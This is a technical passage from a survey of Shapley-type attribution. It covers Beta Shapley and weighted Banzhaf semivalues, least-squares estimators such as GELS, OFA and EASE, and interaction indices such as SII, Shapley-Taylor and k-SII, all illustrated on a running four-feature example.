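Kwon and Zou proposed Beta Shapley values in 2022, taking μ to be a beta distribution, which can put most of its weight near 0, near 1 or in the middle. In the notation of Li and Yu, Beta(α, β) has a density proportional to $p^{\beta-1}(1-p)^{\alpha-1}$, so a large α gives more weight to small coalitions and a large β to large ones. Beta(1, 1) gives the Shapley value. The table shows several of these values for the running example.

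| Semivalue | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Features 3 and 4, each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty coalition only (p = 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Beta(4, 1) | 3.14 | 1.14 | 0.34 | 4.97 |
| Banzhaf (p = 0.5) | 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 12 |
| Beta(2, 2) | 6.4 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 15.6 |
| Shapley, or Beta(1, 1) | 7 | 5 | 3 | 18 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, p = 0.8 | 11.344 | 9.344 | 6.144 | 32.976 |
| Beta(1, 4) | 12.06 | 10.06 | 6.86 | 35.83 |
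| Leave-one-out (p = 1) | 18 | 16 | 12 | 58 |

Only the Shapley scores add up to 18. At p = 0.8, four features each receive 0.512 of the same 12, so the scores add up to more than the value of the game.

The features have the same order in every row of this example, but in other cases the order can depend on p. If one feature has a coefficient of 3 on its own and two others share a pair coefficient of 4, each member of the pair scores 4p, which is higher than the single feature's score of 3 when p exceeds 0.75.

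### Which weighting to use

Data valuation gives the clearest reason to favour small coalitions. Adding one training example can noticeably change the accuracy of a model trained on 50 examples, but for a model trained on 10,000, the change may be smaller than the variation between two random seeds. Beta(4, 1) puts most of its weight on small coalitions, where the signal is large, and Kwon and Zou call their method "noise-reduced" in the paper's title. However, a model trained on a handful of examples may behave quite differently from the model that the user will deploy.

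Weighted Banzhaf values with p above 0.5 suit feature attribution when inputs missing half their features make little sense. In the nine-word film review, 91% of the coalitions drawn at p = 0.8 keep at least six words, compared with 25% at p = 0.5. A higher p also preserves more of an effect that requires many features. If the effect of 12 in the running example required twenty features, each would receive 0.17 at p = 0.8 and almost nothing at p = 0.5.

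Li and Yu cite experiments, by Kwon and Zou and from their own earlier work, in which the best-performing semivalue changed with the task. They conclude that practitioners may have to estimate several semivalues and keep the one that works best. This is reasonable when the user can measure success, for example by the accuracy of a model retrained without the lowest-valued examples. Someone who wants to explain a single prediction has no such test, and should choose the weighting according to which coalition sizes matter to the question.

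### The constant that regression leaves undetermined

Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo (1998) studied additive fits with any non-negative weights on coalition size, subject to the efficiency constraint. If coalitions of size s have weight $w_{s-1} + w_s$, the fit gives each feature its semivalue plus a constant that is the same for all features. For the Shapley value, this weight is the Shapley kernel up to a constant factor.

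The constant comes from rewriting the definition of the semivalue. Each v(S) enters the score of a member of S with weight $w_{s-1}$ and the score of a non-member with weight $-w_s$. Adding $w_s v(S)$ for the members and subtracting it for everyone gives

$$\theta_i = \sum_{S \ni i,\; S \neq N} (w_{s-1} + w_s)\, v(S) \;+\; \Big[w_{n-1} v(N) - \sum_{S \neq N} w_s\, v(S)\Big].$$

Only the first sum depends on i. The bracket sums over almost all coalitions. An additive regression with these weights gives the first sum plus its own constant, because its matrix has one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else.

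With Banzhaf weights in the running example, an unconstrained fit without an intercept to the fourteen coalitions between the empty and full ones returns 3.5, 1.5, −0.5 and −0.5, each too low by 2. With the efficiency constraint, the fit returns 7, 5, 3 and 3, each too high by 1.5. At p = 0.8, the constrained fit returns 7.6, 5.6, 2.4 and 2.4, but the true scores are 11.344, 9.344, 6.144 and 6.144.

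Shapley values are efficient, meaning they add up to v(N) − v(∅), so two evaluations are enough to fix the constant. No other semivalue is efficient, so the total of its scores is also unknown and depends on exponentially many coalitions.

The constant does not affect the ranking, so a user who wants to drop the lowest-valued tenth of a training set can ignore it. But it can change the sign of a score, as it does for features 3 and 4 in the unconstrained fit, so it matters to a user who wants to know whether an example is harmful.

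### Weighted Banzhaf values need only an intercept

Weighted Banzhaf values avoid this problem. Marichal and Mathonet proved in 2011 that these values are exactly the coefficients of a weighted least-squares fit of an additive model with an intercept, where each coalition's weight is its probability when each feature is present independently with probability p. To estimate them, one samples coalitions from this distribution, evaluates v on them and runs ordinary least squares with an intercept.

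The proof works as it does for p = 1/2, because the columns are again uncorrelated. At p = 0.8, the fit in the running example predicts 15.7 for the full coalition, whose value is 18. The intercept, −17.3, is the prediction for the empty coalition, whose value is 0. The error for the empty coalition gets little weight in the fit because that coalition has a probability of only 0.0016.

At p = 1/2, a coalition and its complement are equally likely to be drawn, an advantage that does not carry over to other values of p. At p = 0.8, for example, the complement of a coalition that keeps 80% of the features keeps 20% and would almost never be drawn. Evaluating it anyway would require very unequal weights.

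Uncorrelated columns also make regularisation simple. Li and Yu show that a lasso penalty moves each weighted Banzhaf value towards zero by the same fixed amount, stopping at zero. A ridge penalty multiplies all of them by a common factor. Someone fitting datamodels under this sampling can therefore try many penalties without evaluating or fitting anything again.

Beta Shapley values get no such help from the intercept, since their coalitions do not come from independent coin flips with one fixed probability.

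### Adding a feature that does nothing

Li and Yu (2024), in *Faster Approximation of Probabilistic and Distributional Values via Least Squares*, determine the constant by adding a null player, an artificial feature n + 1 that never changes the output and so has a semivalue of zero by definition. In a regression on all n + 1 features, each coefficient is the feature's semivalue plus the same constant, so the null player's coefficient equals the constant. Subtracting it from the other coefficients gives their semivalues.

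For the Banzhaf value of the running example, the enlarged regression returns 4.15, 2.15, 0.15 and 0.15 for the real features and −1.35 for the null player. Subtracting −1.35 from each of the first four gives the Banzhaf values 5.5, 3.5, 1.5 and 1.5. In the enlarged problem, a coalition of size s, counting the null player if present, has weight $w_{s-1}$. The null player needs no new kind of evaluation, because v takes the same value with and without it.

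Their estimator, GELS (Generic Estimator based on Least Squares), does not actually solve a regression on the sample. It uses the exact form of the solution:

1. Draw a size s between 1 and n with probability proportional to $\binom{n+1}{s} w_{s-1}$, and then a random coalition of that size from the n + 1 players.
2. Evaluate v on the real features in the coalition.
3. Update a running mean of v for every player in the coalition.
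4. For each feature, subtract the null player's mean from the feature's mean and multiply by a known constant.

GELS is thus a difference of averages, like maximum sample reuse (MSR), and lacks the adjustment for other features that makes a fitted regression accurate. Sampling error in the null player's mean also shifts all the scores together.

MSR extends only to weighted Banzhaf values. As Li and Yu restate the condition, a single sampling distribution works only if the ratio $w_{t+1}/w_t$ is the same for every $t$. This ratio is p/(1 − p) for weighted Banzhaf values, but it is not constant for any Beta Shapley value. GELS does not require a constant ratio.

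Li and Yu prove that, for a bounded game, GELS needs on the order of $n \log n$ evaluations for the Banzhaf value and for Beta Shapley values with α and β above 1. The bound for sampling marginal contributions separately for each feature is $n^2 \log n$. When α or β equals 1, which includes the Shapley value, their bound for GELS has an extra factor of $\log^2 n$.

They tested GELS on games with 24 training examples as players, small enough to compute exact values. For Beta(2, 2), GELS and its ranking-only version were the most accurate estimators. For the Banzhaf value, GELS had a larger error than MSR but ranked the examples about as well. For the Shapley value, a version that uses efficiency in place of the null player converged much faster than GELS, which suggests that knowing the total of the values helps much more than adding a null player. With complementary pairs, this version is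 identical to Covert and Lee's unbiased KernelSHAP.

The regression form can also serve as a loss function for a neural network. Li and Yu trained a small network to predict the value of a training example from the example itself, with one extra parameter standing in for the null player. Training used about 1,000 evaluations for each of 10,000 examples. The network ranked unseen examples better than Monte Carlo estimates that used 20,000 evaluations per example, but its predicted magnitudes were much less reliable than its ranking.

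### The generalised regression in Kernel Banzhaf

In the *Kernel Banzhaf* paper, Liu and colleagues take a different route and put the semivalue's weights into the columns instead of the rows. The entry for coalition S and feature i is proportional to $w_{|S|-1}$ if i is in S and to $-w_{|S|}$ if it is not. Multiplying the transposed matrix by the values of v then gives the semivalue by construction, up to a known factor. Inverting the rest of the least-squares formula leaves a correction that one can compute:

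$$\theta_i = x_i + b_n \sum_{j=1}^n x_j,$$

where x is the regression solution and $b_n$ depends only on n and the weights. For weighted Banzhaf values their formula works out to $b_n = (2p-1)^2$, which is 0 at p = 0.5 and 0.36 at p = 0.8. In the running example at p = 0.8, the regression returns 6.48, 4.48, 1.28 and 1.28. These add up to 13.51, and adding 0.36 times this sum to each gives the correct scores.

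The constant is now known in principle, but the error guarantee pays for it. With on the order of $n\log(n/\delta) + n\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon$ evaluations, sampled with suitable probabilities, the estimate satisfies

$$\|\tilde\theta - \theta\|^2 \le \epsilon\,\gamma\,(1 + n b_n)^3\, \|\theta\|^2$$

with probability 1 − δ, where γ again compares the part of v that the regression misses with the part that it fits. Two of the three factors of $1 + nb_n$ come from the correction step. If the regression errs by the same amount on every feature, the correction multiplies that error by $1 + nb_n$, and the bound contains the square. The third factor comes from a general inequality in the proof.

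With 100 features and p = 0.8, the cube is 37³, or about 50,000. For the Shapley value with 100 features, $b_n$ is about 0.96 and the cube is about 900,000. Since the leading term in the budget grows as 1/ε, keeping the same guarantee would multiply the number of evaluations by the cube. Actual errors should be smaller, because the bound assumes that the errors combine in the worst possible way. But Liu and colleagues found signs of a real loss of accuracy in initial experiments, and they left the method for future work. This loss is avoidable for weighted Banzhaf values, because the regression with an intercept needs no correction.

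### One sample for many semivalues

A user who wants to compare ten semivalues would rather not draw a separate sample of coalitions for each. In principle, one can draw coalitions for one semivalue and reweight them for another, but the ratios between the weights can be enormous. With 24 players, the marginal contribution to the empty coalition has a weight of 1/24 under the Shapley value and 1/2²³ under the Banzhaf value. Reweighting a Banzhaf sample to estimate Shapley values therefore multiplies this contribution by about 350,000 in the rare case that it is sampled.

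In *One Sample Fits All*, Li and Yu avoid these ratios by storing averages for each coalition size. Any semivalue satisfies

$$\theta_i = \sum_{s=1}^{n} m_s\Big(\text{mean of } v \text{ over } |S| = s,\ i \in S \;-\; \text{mean of } v \text{ over } |S| = s-1,\ i \notin S\Big),$$

where $m_s = \binom{n-1}{s-1} w_{s-1}$ is the total weight on marginal contributions to coalitions of size s − 1. These weights add up to 1, so none of them magnifies an error. The averages do not depend on the semivalue. In the running example, the differences for feature 1 are its mean marginal contributions at each size, 2, 10/3, 14/3 and 18, and weighting them by 0.008, 0.096, 0.384 and 0.512 gives its score of 11.344 at p = 0.8.

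Their method, OFA, computes the averages for the smallest and largest coalitions exactly, using 2n + 2 evaluations. It estimates the rest from one random sample of coalitions, each of which updates one average for every feature. It draws each coalition's size s with probability proportional to $1/\sqrt{s(n-s)}$, which minimises their error bound averaged over all possible weightings.

This single sample needs on the order of $n \log n$ evaluations for all Beta Shapley values with α and β of at least 1. Weighted Banzhaf values need $\sqrt{n}$ times as many, because nearly all their weight falls in a narrow band of coalition sizes. With 100 features, about 16% of the draws fall between sizes 40 and 60, where the Banzhaf value has nearly all its weight. A second version, OFA-S, tunes the size probabilities to one chosen semivalue and needs only on the order of $n \log n$ evaluations for it,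 but its sample no longer suits all the others equally well.

Li and Yu compared OFA with other estimators that can reuse one sample, on 18 semivalues and six games. OFA had the lowest average error on all 18 semivalues. OFA-S also beat the specialised estimators, except on the artificial games. But the budgets were large. The games with 24 players allowed 20,000 evaluations per player, or 480,000 in total, which is about 3% of all coalitions. These results are weak evidence about performance with 20 evaluations per feature. At that budget, with 100 features, a typical average in OFA's table would use only about seven coalitions.

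### Averages and regressions under one error formula

The estimators fall into two families: weighted averages, such as MSR and OFA, and weighted least-squares fits, such as KernelSHAP. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that the errors of both have the same leading term.

Suppose an estimator draws m coalitions independently, each coalition S with probability q(S). Define $\gamma_i(S)$ as $w_{|S|-1}/q(S)$ if i is in S and $-w_{|S|}/q(S)$ if it is not. To first order, the expected squared error over all features is

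$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^n \operatorname{Var}\big[\gamma_i(S)\,(v(S) - h_i(S))\big].$$

Under the same sampling, the estimators differ only in the function $h_i$, which stands in for v. A plain weighted average, such as unbiased KernelSHAP, has $h_i = 0$. MSR and OFA divide the coalitions into groups and in effect subtract a group average. For a regression, $h_i$ is the best weighted fit to the whole game. The estimators do not need to compute $h_i$, since it follows from how they are built.

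For the Banzhaf value of the running example with uniform independent draws, the variances sum to 401 for the plain weighted average, 280 for MSR and 139 for regression with an intercept. At the same large budget, regression therefore has about half the squared error of MSR.

In this case the regression is also the best choice among additive functions, because $\gamma_i(S)$ is always +2 or −2 and the variance is a multiple of the squared residual. Under other semivalues or sampling rules, the magnitude of $\gamma_i(S)$ varies between coalitions. The regression then minimises one weighted error while the accuracy of the scores depends on another, so a different additive function may give more accurate scores.

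The formula drops a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/m, and Liu, Lee and colleagues prove that it is negligible given enough evaluations. They assume that v is bounded and that the stand-in functions cannot reproduce v exactly, and they add a small ridge penalty to the regression estimators. For Shapley values, on the order of $n \log n$ evaluations suffice for OFA and $n \log^4 n$ for KernelSHAP. With 100 features, $\log^4 n$ is about 450, so even with a constant of 1, the guarantee for KernelSHAP would require about 450 evaluations per feature. Far fewer may be enough, but the proof does not cover 20 per feature.

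Their own estimator, EASE, is designed to minimise the leading term directly. It uses 20% of the budget on a pilot sample to estimate which coalition sizes leave the largest weighted residuals. It then samples those sizes more often, fits the stand-in functions to the variance formula, and corrects the stand-ins' exact semivalues with a weighted average of the residuals. RegressionMSR, an earlier method from Witter and colleagues, makes a similar correction but fixes its sampling probabilities in advance.

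Liu, Lee and colleagues first tested EASE on random games with 40 players, where they could set how much of the variation came from single players and pairs. When single players and pairs accounted for a quarter of the variation, EASE had a lower error on Shapley values than RegressionMSR, OFA and PolySHAP (KernelSHAP with added interaction columns) when each was compared using the same class of stand-in functions. The lead over RegressionMSR narrowed as that share rose to three quarters, because a simple fit then left less for better sampling to correct. The curves average ten runs on a single game per setting, so they do not show how the results vary between games.

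On the 40-player game, the two versions of EASE were the most accurate for the Shapley value, Beta(4, 1) and Beta(1, 4). They were competitive but not always best for weighted Banzhaf values at p = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The competitors listed for this benchmark do not include Kernel Banzhaf, whose regression is the natural baseline at p = 0.5.

The six tests on real data covered only Shapley values. The players were 16 image patches, 30 to 101 table columns, or the 50 US states as sources of training data. EASE had the lowest error over most budgets up to 200 evaluations per player, with the largest gains for the states and the image patches. RegressionMSR came close to EASE on the three tabular data sets. Exact values were infeasible to compute for the states, so errors there were measured against an OFA estimate from 200,000 evaluations.

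## Interaction indices: what they measure and how they differ

A semivalue cannot show whether features 1 and 2 raise the output separately or only together. An interaction index can, because it also scores groups of features. Where a semivalue averages a feature's marginal contributions, an interaction index averages a group's discrete derivatives:

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} w^{s}_{t}\, \Delta_S(T), \qquad s = |S|,\; t = |T|.$$

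In the running example, the derivative of the pair {1, 2} is 16 at {3, 4} and 4 at the other three coalitions, so any average lies between 4 and 16. Each of the other five pairs has a derivative of 12 when both remaining features are present and 0 otherwise.

As with a single derivative, a positive score indicates synergy and a negative one redundancy. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) gives a useful picture from decision analysis, where a rule combines ratings on several criteria. With positive interaction the rule behaves like the minimum of two ratings, so both must be good, and with negative interaction it behaves like the maximum. For three features, the derivative is the change in a pair's interaction when the third feature joins:

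$$\Delta_{ijk}(T) = \Delta_{ij}(T \cup \{k\}) - \Delta_{ij}(T).$$

In the running example, the derivative of {1, 2, 3} at the empty coalition is 0, although features 1 and 2 interact. The zero means only that feature 3 does not change their interaction at that coalition.

### The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices

Owen defined a Shapley-type score for pairs in 1972, and Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it about twenty years later. Grabisch extended it to groups of any size. Grabisch and Roubens gave the axioms in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (1999). They believed that game theorists had never considered interaction, but Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal later credited Owen in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices* (2006).

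The Shapley interaction index, or SII, gives every coalition size the same total weight:

$$I_{\text{SII}}(S) = \frac{1}{n-s+1} \sum_{t=0}^{n-s} \binom{n-s}{t}^{-1} \sum_{|T| = t} \Delta_S(T) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{a(T)}{t-s+1}.$$

For {1, 2}, the mean derivatives at sizes 0, 1 and 2 are 4, 4 and 16, so the score is their average, 8. For every other pair they are 0, 0 and 12, so the score is 4. The Möbius form gives the same scores, 4 + 12/3 = 8 and 12/3 = 4. Its denominator, t − s + 1, is the number of players in T after S is merged into one player, and these players share a(T) equally.

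The Banzhaf interaction index gives every coalition the same weight:

$$I_{\text{B}}(S) = \frac{1}{2^{n-s}} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \Delta_S(T) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{a(T)}{2^{t-s}}.$$

The pair {1, 2} scores (4 + 4 + 4 + 16)/4 = 7, and every other pair scores 3. For a single feature, the two indices reduce to the Shapley and Banzhaf values.

The Banzhaf version keeps a form of 2-efficiency. If features 3 and 4 merge, the interaction of feature 1 with the merged feature is 12/2 = 6, the sum of its separate interactions with features 3 and 4 (3 + 3). Under SII the merged interaction is also 6, but the separate interactions are 4 each and sum to 8.

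Neither index's scores add up to the prediction. The full coalition is worth 18, but the single and pair scores add up to 18 + 28 = 46 under SII and 12 + 22 = 34 under Banzhaf. SII counts the 12 once in the single scores, as four shares of 3, and twice more in the pair scores, as six shares of 4.

### Four axioms leave the choice open

The four properties that determine the Shapley value extend to groups, with additivity widened to linearity:

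- Linearity: the scores of a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the games' scores.
- Symmetry: relabelling the features relabels the scores and changes nothing else.
- Dummy: a feature that adds the same amount to every coalition gets that amount as its own score, and every larger group containing it gets zero.
- Efficiency: the scores of all groups up to a chosen order k add up to v(N) − v(∅).

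Grabisch and Roubens prove that the first three axioms force an index to be a weighted sum of discrete derivatives. Linearity makes the score of S a weighted sum of the values of v. If i is in S, then i is a dummy in the unanimity game of any group that lacks i, so S must score zero in that game. Applying this to all such games shows that the weights on v(T) and v(T ∪ {i}) are equal and opposite for every T without i. Since this holds for each i in S, the values can enter only in the alternating pattern of a discrete derivative. Symmetry makes the weights depend only on the sizes of S and T.

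For single features, efficiency settles the weights, because it forces the equal split of 1/t in a unanimity game on t features. When pairs have scores too, symmetry gives every member some score x and every pair of members some score y, and efficiency requires

$$t\,x + \binom{t}{2}\, y = 1.$$

This is one equation with two unknowns for each group size from 2 to n. The 12 in the running example could be split as 0 per feature and 2 per pair, −3 per feature and 4 per pair, or 3 per feature and 0 per pair. The four axioms do not ensure that an index detects interactions, because an index that reports the Shapley values and gives every pair a zero satisfies all of them.

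The axioms do fix the combination x + (t − 1)y/2, which equals 1/t in every solution of the equation. If we split each pair's score equally between its two members and add the halves to the members' own scores, we recover the Shapley values, whichever efficient index we started from. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) draw their bar charts this way in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*.

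### Recursion

Grabisch and Roubens add a recursive axiom instead of efficiency. The interaction between i and j must equal the value of i when j is always present, minus the value of i when j is always absent. The same rule extends to larger groups, one member at a time.

With feature 2 always present, the example becomes a game on features 1, 3 and 4 with coefficients of 6 on {1} and 12 on {1, 3, 4}. The Shapley value of feature 1 is then 6 + 12/3 = 10. Without feature 2 it is 2, and the difference, 8, is the SII score. With Banzhaf values, the same calculation gives 9 − 2 = 7. Fumagalli and colleagues use an equivalent form of the axiom, which takes the value of the merged player and subtracts the value each feature has when the other is absent, giving 10 − 2 − 0 = 8.

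Recursion determines the scores of larger sets from the scores of single players. Starting from Shapley values gives the Shapley interaction index (SII), and starting from Banzhaf values gives the Banzhaf interaction index.

For pairs, the axiom seems close to what most people mean by interaction. However, Fujimoto and colleagues call it technical and "tailor-made", and Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, object that it secures uniqueness at the potential expense of other properties. These criticisms apply less to the indices themselves, because other axioms lead to the same indices.

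Fujimoto and colleagues use partnerships, which are groups that contribute nothing until all their members are present. A partnership behaves like a single player, so its interaction score should equal the merged player's value. In the game formed by the 12 alone, {1, 2} is a partnership. The merged player is one of three who share the 12, so its Shapley value is 4, which matches the SII of {1, 2}. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (Patel, Strobel and Zick, 2020) characterizes the Banzhaf version without recursion or linearity. It uses symmetry, 2-efficiency, monotonicity (larger derivatives in every coalition must give a larger score), and the condition that the full set's score equals its Möbius coefficient.

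The more serious drawback of recursion is that SII loses efficiency. The single scores under SII are Shapley values, which already add up to 18, so efficiency would require the pair scores to add up to zero. In the example they add up to 28.

### The Shapley-Taylor index

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, keep efficiency and drop recursion. Their index depends on the highest order k that the user wants to report:

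$$I_{\text{ST}}(S) = \begin{cases} \Delta_S(\varnothing) = a(S) & \text{if } s < k, \\[4pt] \dfrac{k}{n} \displaystyle\sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \binom{n-1}{t}^{-1} \Delta_S(T) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \dfrac{a(T)}{\binom{t}{k}} & \text{if } s = k. \end{cases}$$

The top-order formula averages the derivative of S over random orderings of the features. In each ordering, it takes the derivative at the set of features that come before every member of S. SII instead merges S into one player before ordering the players.

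At k = 2, the single scores in the example are 2, 0, 0 and 0. The pair {1, 2} scores 6, with weight 1/2 on the empty coalition and 1/6 on each of the other three coalitions. Each of the other five pairs scores 12/6 = 2, so the total is 2 + 6 + 10 = 18.

The additional axiom, interaction distribution, requires that in a unanimity game on a group T, any proper subset of T with fewer than k members scores zero. An effect of 12 that needs four features then goes entirely to the pairs, and by symmetry each of the six pairs gets 2. In the equation above, the axiom sets x to zero and leaves y as the only unknown.

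This is appealing because every score below the top order contains only effects of its own size. But it also means that, apart from the baseline, a single feature's score uses only the model's output with every other feature missing. For the word "not" in the film review, that score is probably close to zero. The top-order scores then include all the effects that the lower orders leave out.

Tsai and colleagues show what can go wrong with a game on eleven people. A task needs at least two people. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair reduces it by p, so v(S) = |S| − p·|S|(|S| − 1)/2 for two or more people and 0 otherwise. One would expect a pair score of about −p. These are the scores that they report:

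| Index at order 2 | Single, p = 0.1 | Pair, p = 0.1 | Single, p = 0.2 | Pair, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.51 | −0.113 | 0.009 | −0.213 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The indices differ because they weight a pair's derivatives differently. The derivative is 2 − p at the empty coalition, because two people together pass the threshold. It is −1 − p when one other person is present and −p when two or more are. The weight on the empty coalition is 2/11 under Shapley-Taylor, 1/10 under SII and 1/512 under Banzhaf. At p = 0.2, Shapley-Taylor is zero for every person and every pair. In a symmetric game, its order-2 values depend only on the worth of one person alone and of all eleven together, and both are zero here.

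The odd behavior in that example does occur at the smallest coalitions, which Shapley-Taylor emphasizes. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue the opposite case with a majority vote of three features, where the output is 1 if at least two are present. Any two features are complements when the third is absent (derivative 1) and substitutes when it is present (derivative −1). SII gives every pair 0, while Shapley-Taylor gives 1/3. They regard the zero as a failure, because a majority vote consists entirely of interaction. The zero is a correct average of two opposite effects, but a user who reads it as "these features are independent" will be wrong.

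### k-SII and its Bernoulli numbers

Bordt and von Luxburg keep SII at the top order and correct the scores below it until everything adds up. They call the result n-Shapley values, but k-SII has become the more common name, and the case k = 2 already existed as Shapley interaction values. The definition builds up one order at a time, starting from the Shapley values at k = 1:

$$\Phi_k(S) = \begin{cases} I_{\text{SII}}(S) & \text{if } s = k, \\[4pt] \Phi_{k-1}(S) + B_{k-s} \displaystyle\sum_{K \subseteq N \setminus S,\; |K| = k-s} I_{\text{SII}}(S \cup K) & \text{if } s < k. \end{cases}$$

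The constants are the Bernoulli numbers $B_0 = 1$, $B_1 = -1/2$, $B_2 = 1/6$, $B_3 = 0$ and so on. At order 2, each feature's score is its Shapley value minus half the sum of its pair scores. Feature 1 gets 7 − (8 + 4 + 4)/2 = −1, feature 2 gets 5 − 8 = −3, and features 3 and 4 get 3 − 6 = −3 each. These scores sum to −10 and the pair scores sum to 28, so the total is 18.

The Möbius form shows what the Bernoulli numbers do. Substituting the Möbius form of SII into the recursion gives

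$$\Phi_k(S) = a(S) + \sum_{T \supsetneq S,\; t > k} a(T) \sum_{j=0}^{k-s} \binom{t-s}{j} \frac{B_j}{t-s-j+1}.$$

Groups T larger than S but within order k drop out because their coefficients would be proportional to $\sum_{j=0}^{m} \binom{m+1}{j} B_j$, where m = t − s. The Bernoulli numbers are defined so that this sum is zero for every m ≥ 1. Without the correction, the 4 belonging to {1, 2} would appear in the scores of features 1 and 2 as well as in the score of the pair. Fumagalli and colleagues note that no other weights make the scores efficient.

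Effects above order k still change the lower-order scores. At order 2, a group T of t features with effect a(T) adds a(T)(1/t − 1/2) to each member's own score. For t above 2, this contribution has the opposite sign to a(T). For example, an effect of 12 among four features adds −3 to each feature's score.

That makes the single scores hard to interpret. Feature 3 never lowers the output of any coalition in the example, yet its score is −3. The negative score corrects for pair scores that overcount the 12 and doesn't mean that feature 3 is harmful. Dhamdhere and colleagues had already made this objection to the order-2 version, using the function $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c\,x_1x_2x_3$ on features that are either present or absent. Each pair gets c/2, so the pairs together get 1.5c, although the interaction contributes only c. They give the single scores as 1 − c/3, but the correct value is 1 − c/6,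 because the scores must sum to 3 + c. The objection still holds, but the single scores turn negative when c exceeds 6 rather than 3.

The four indices on the running example at order 2 are:

| Index | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Features 3 and 4, each | Pair {1, 2} | Other five pairs, each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 7 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 46 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 7 | 3 | 34 |
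| Shapley-Taylor | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 18 |
| k-SII | −1 | −3 | −3 | 8 | 4 | 18 |

The indices disagree about pairs only because of the 12. Without it, every index would give 4 to {1, 2} and 0 to the other pairs. Bordt and von Luxburg prove more generally that if a game has no Möbius coefficients above order k, the efficient indices k-SII and Shapley-Taylor both return the coefficients themselves. A large gap between the two is therefore a sign that the model has effects of a higher order than the user has chosen to report.

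Raising the order closes the gap, but not smoothly. At k = 3, Shapley-Taylor gives 4 to {1, 2}, 0 to the other pairs and 3 to each of the four triples. Under k-SII, {1, 2} falls from 8 to 2, the other pairs fall from 4 to −2, and each triple gets 6. The single scores are 2, 0, 0 and 0 under both. At k = 4, both indices equal the Möbius coefficients. So for the same game, k-SII scores the pair {3, 4} as synergy at order 2 (4), redundancy at order 3 (−2) and no interaction at order 4 (0). SII gives this pair 4 at every order because its scores do not depend on k.

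SII and the Banzhaf interaction index are better for measuring how strongly two features depend on each other on average. Efficiency matters when the scores are meant to break down one prediction, but both efficient options, Shapley-Taylor and k-SII, have drawbacks. Shapley-Taylor bases its lower-order scores on nearly empty inputs, and k-SII can give a negative score to a feature that never lowers the output.

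### One family and where its members look

Fujimoto and colleagues study a family that contains SII, the Banzhaf interaction index and the Möbius coefficients. They call its members cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices. In such an index, the weights on the derivatives are non-negative, add up to 1 for each group S, and depend only on the sizes of S, T and N. Semivalues are the case of single features, and the representation by a probability p carries over. Marichal and Mathonet (2007), in *Approximations of Lovász extensions and their induced interaction index*, state it as follows: for each group size s there is one probability distribution $F_s$ on the interval from 0 to 1 such that

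$$w^s_t = \int_0^1 p^t (1-p)^{n-s-t}\, dF_s(p), \qquad I(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} a(T) \int_0^1 p^{t-s}\, dF_s(p).$$

The multilinear extension of the game turns this into a picture. It is the polynomial f(x) that gives the expected value of v when each feature i is present independently with probability $x_i$. For the running example,

$$f(x) = 2x_1 + 4x_1x_2 + 12x_1x_2x_3x_4.$$

The mixed partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ is $4 + 12x_3x_4$, which is the expected discrete derivative of {1, 2}. If all features have the same probability p, this gives the curve 4 + 12p², which rises from 4 when the other features are always absent to 16 when they are always present. Each index in the family is a weighted average of this curve over p, and the indices differ only in how they weight p. For every other pair, the curve is 12p².

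| Index for pairs | Weight on p | Pair {1, 2} | Every other pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | all at p = 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 | density 2(1 − p) | 6 | 2 |
| Banzhaf interaction | all at p = 1/2 | 7 | 3 |
| SII | uniform | 8 | 4 |
| Chaining interaction | density 2p | 10 | 6 |
| Co-Möbius | all at p = 1 | 16 | 12 |

The chaining index, due to Marichal and Roubens, also extends the Shapley value. For a group of size k, it gives large coalitions the weights that Shapley-Taylor at order k gives small ones. The co-Möbius transform is the group's derivative when all other features are present, so it extends leave-one-out to interactions. It would suit someone who cares only about small changes to the complete input.

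The top-order weight of Shapley-Taylor at order k has density $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, with mean 1/(k + 1), so the other features are present a third of the time on average at order 2 and only a sixth of the time at order 5. The index therefore relies more on the model's behaviour on nearly empty inputs as k grows, which makes it less trustworthy if that behaviour is unreliable. Its name comes from the Taylor series at p = 0 of the value along the diagonal, which in the example is 2p + 4p² + 12p⁴. The slope at p = 0 is 2, the sum of the single scores, and the remainder at p = 1 is 16, the sum of the pair scores.

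The lower orders of k-SII are outside the family because they can give an interaction a negative weight. At order 2, the 12 is multiplied by −1/4 in a single feature's score, but an average of p³ can't be negative for any distribution of p. Feature 3 can therefore score −3 even though none of its marginal contributions is negative.

Marichal and Mathonet also note a second definition of the Banzhaf interaction index, which follows from the least-squares work of Hammer and Holzman and its extension by Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens. This definition fits a polynomial with a term for each group of up to s features to all $2^n$ values of the game, weighting the values equally. The coefficient on each group of exactly s features is its Banzhaf interaction index. In the running example, an ordinary regression with columns for single features and pairs gives {1, 2} a coefficient of 7. Tsai and colleagues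 define interaction indices by this kind of fit, with a choice of weights on the coalitions.

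## Faithful interaction indices: the best low-order approximation of a game

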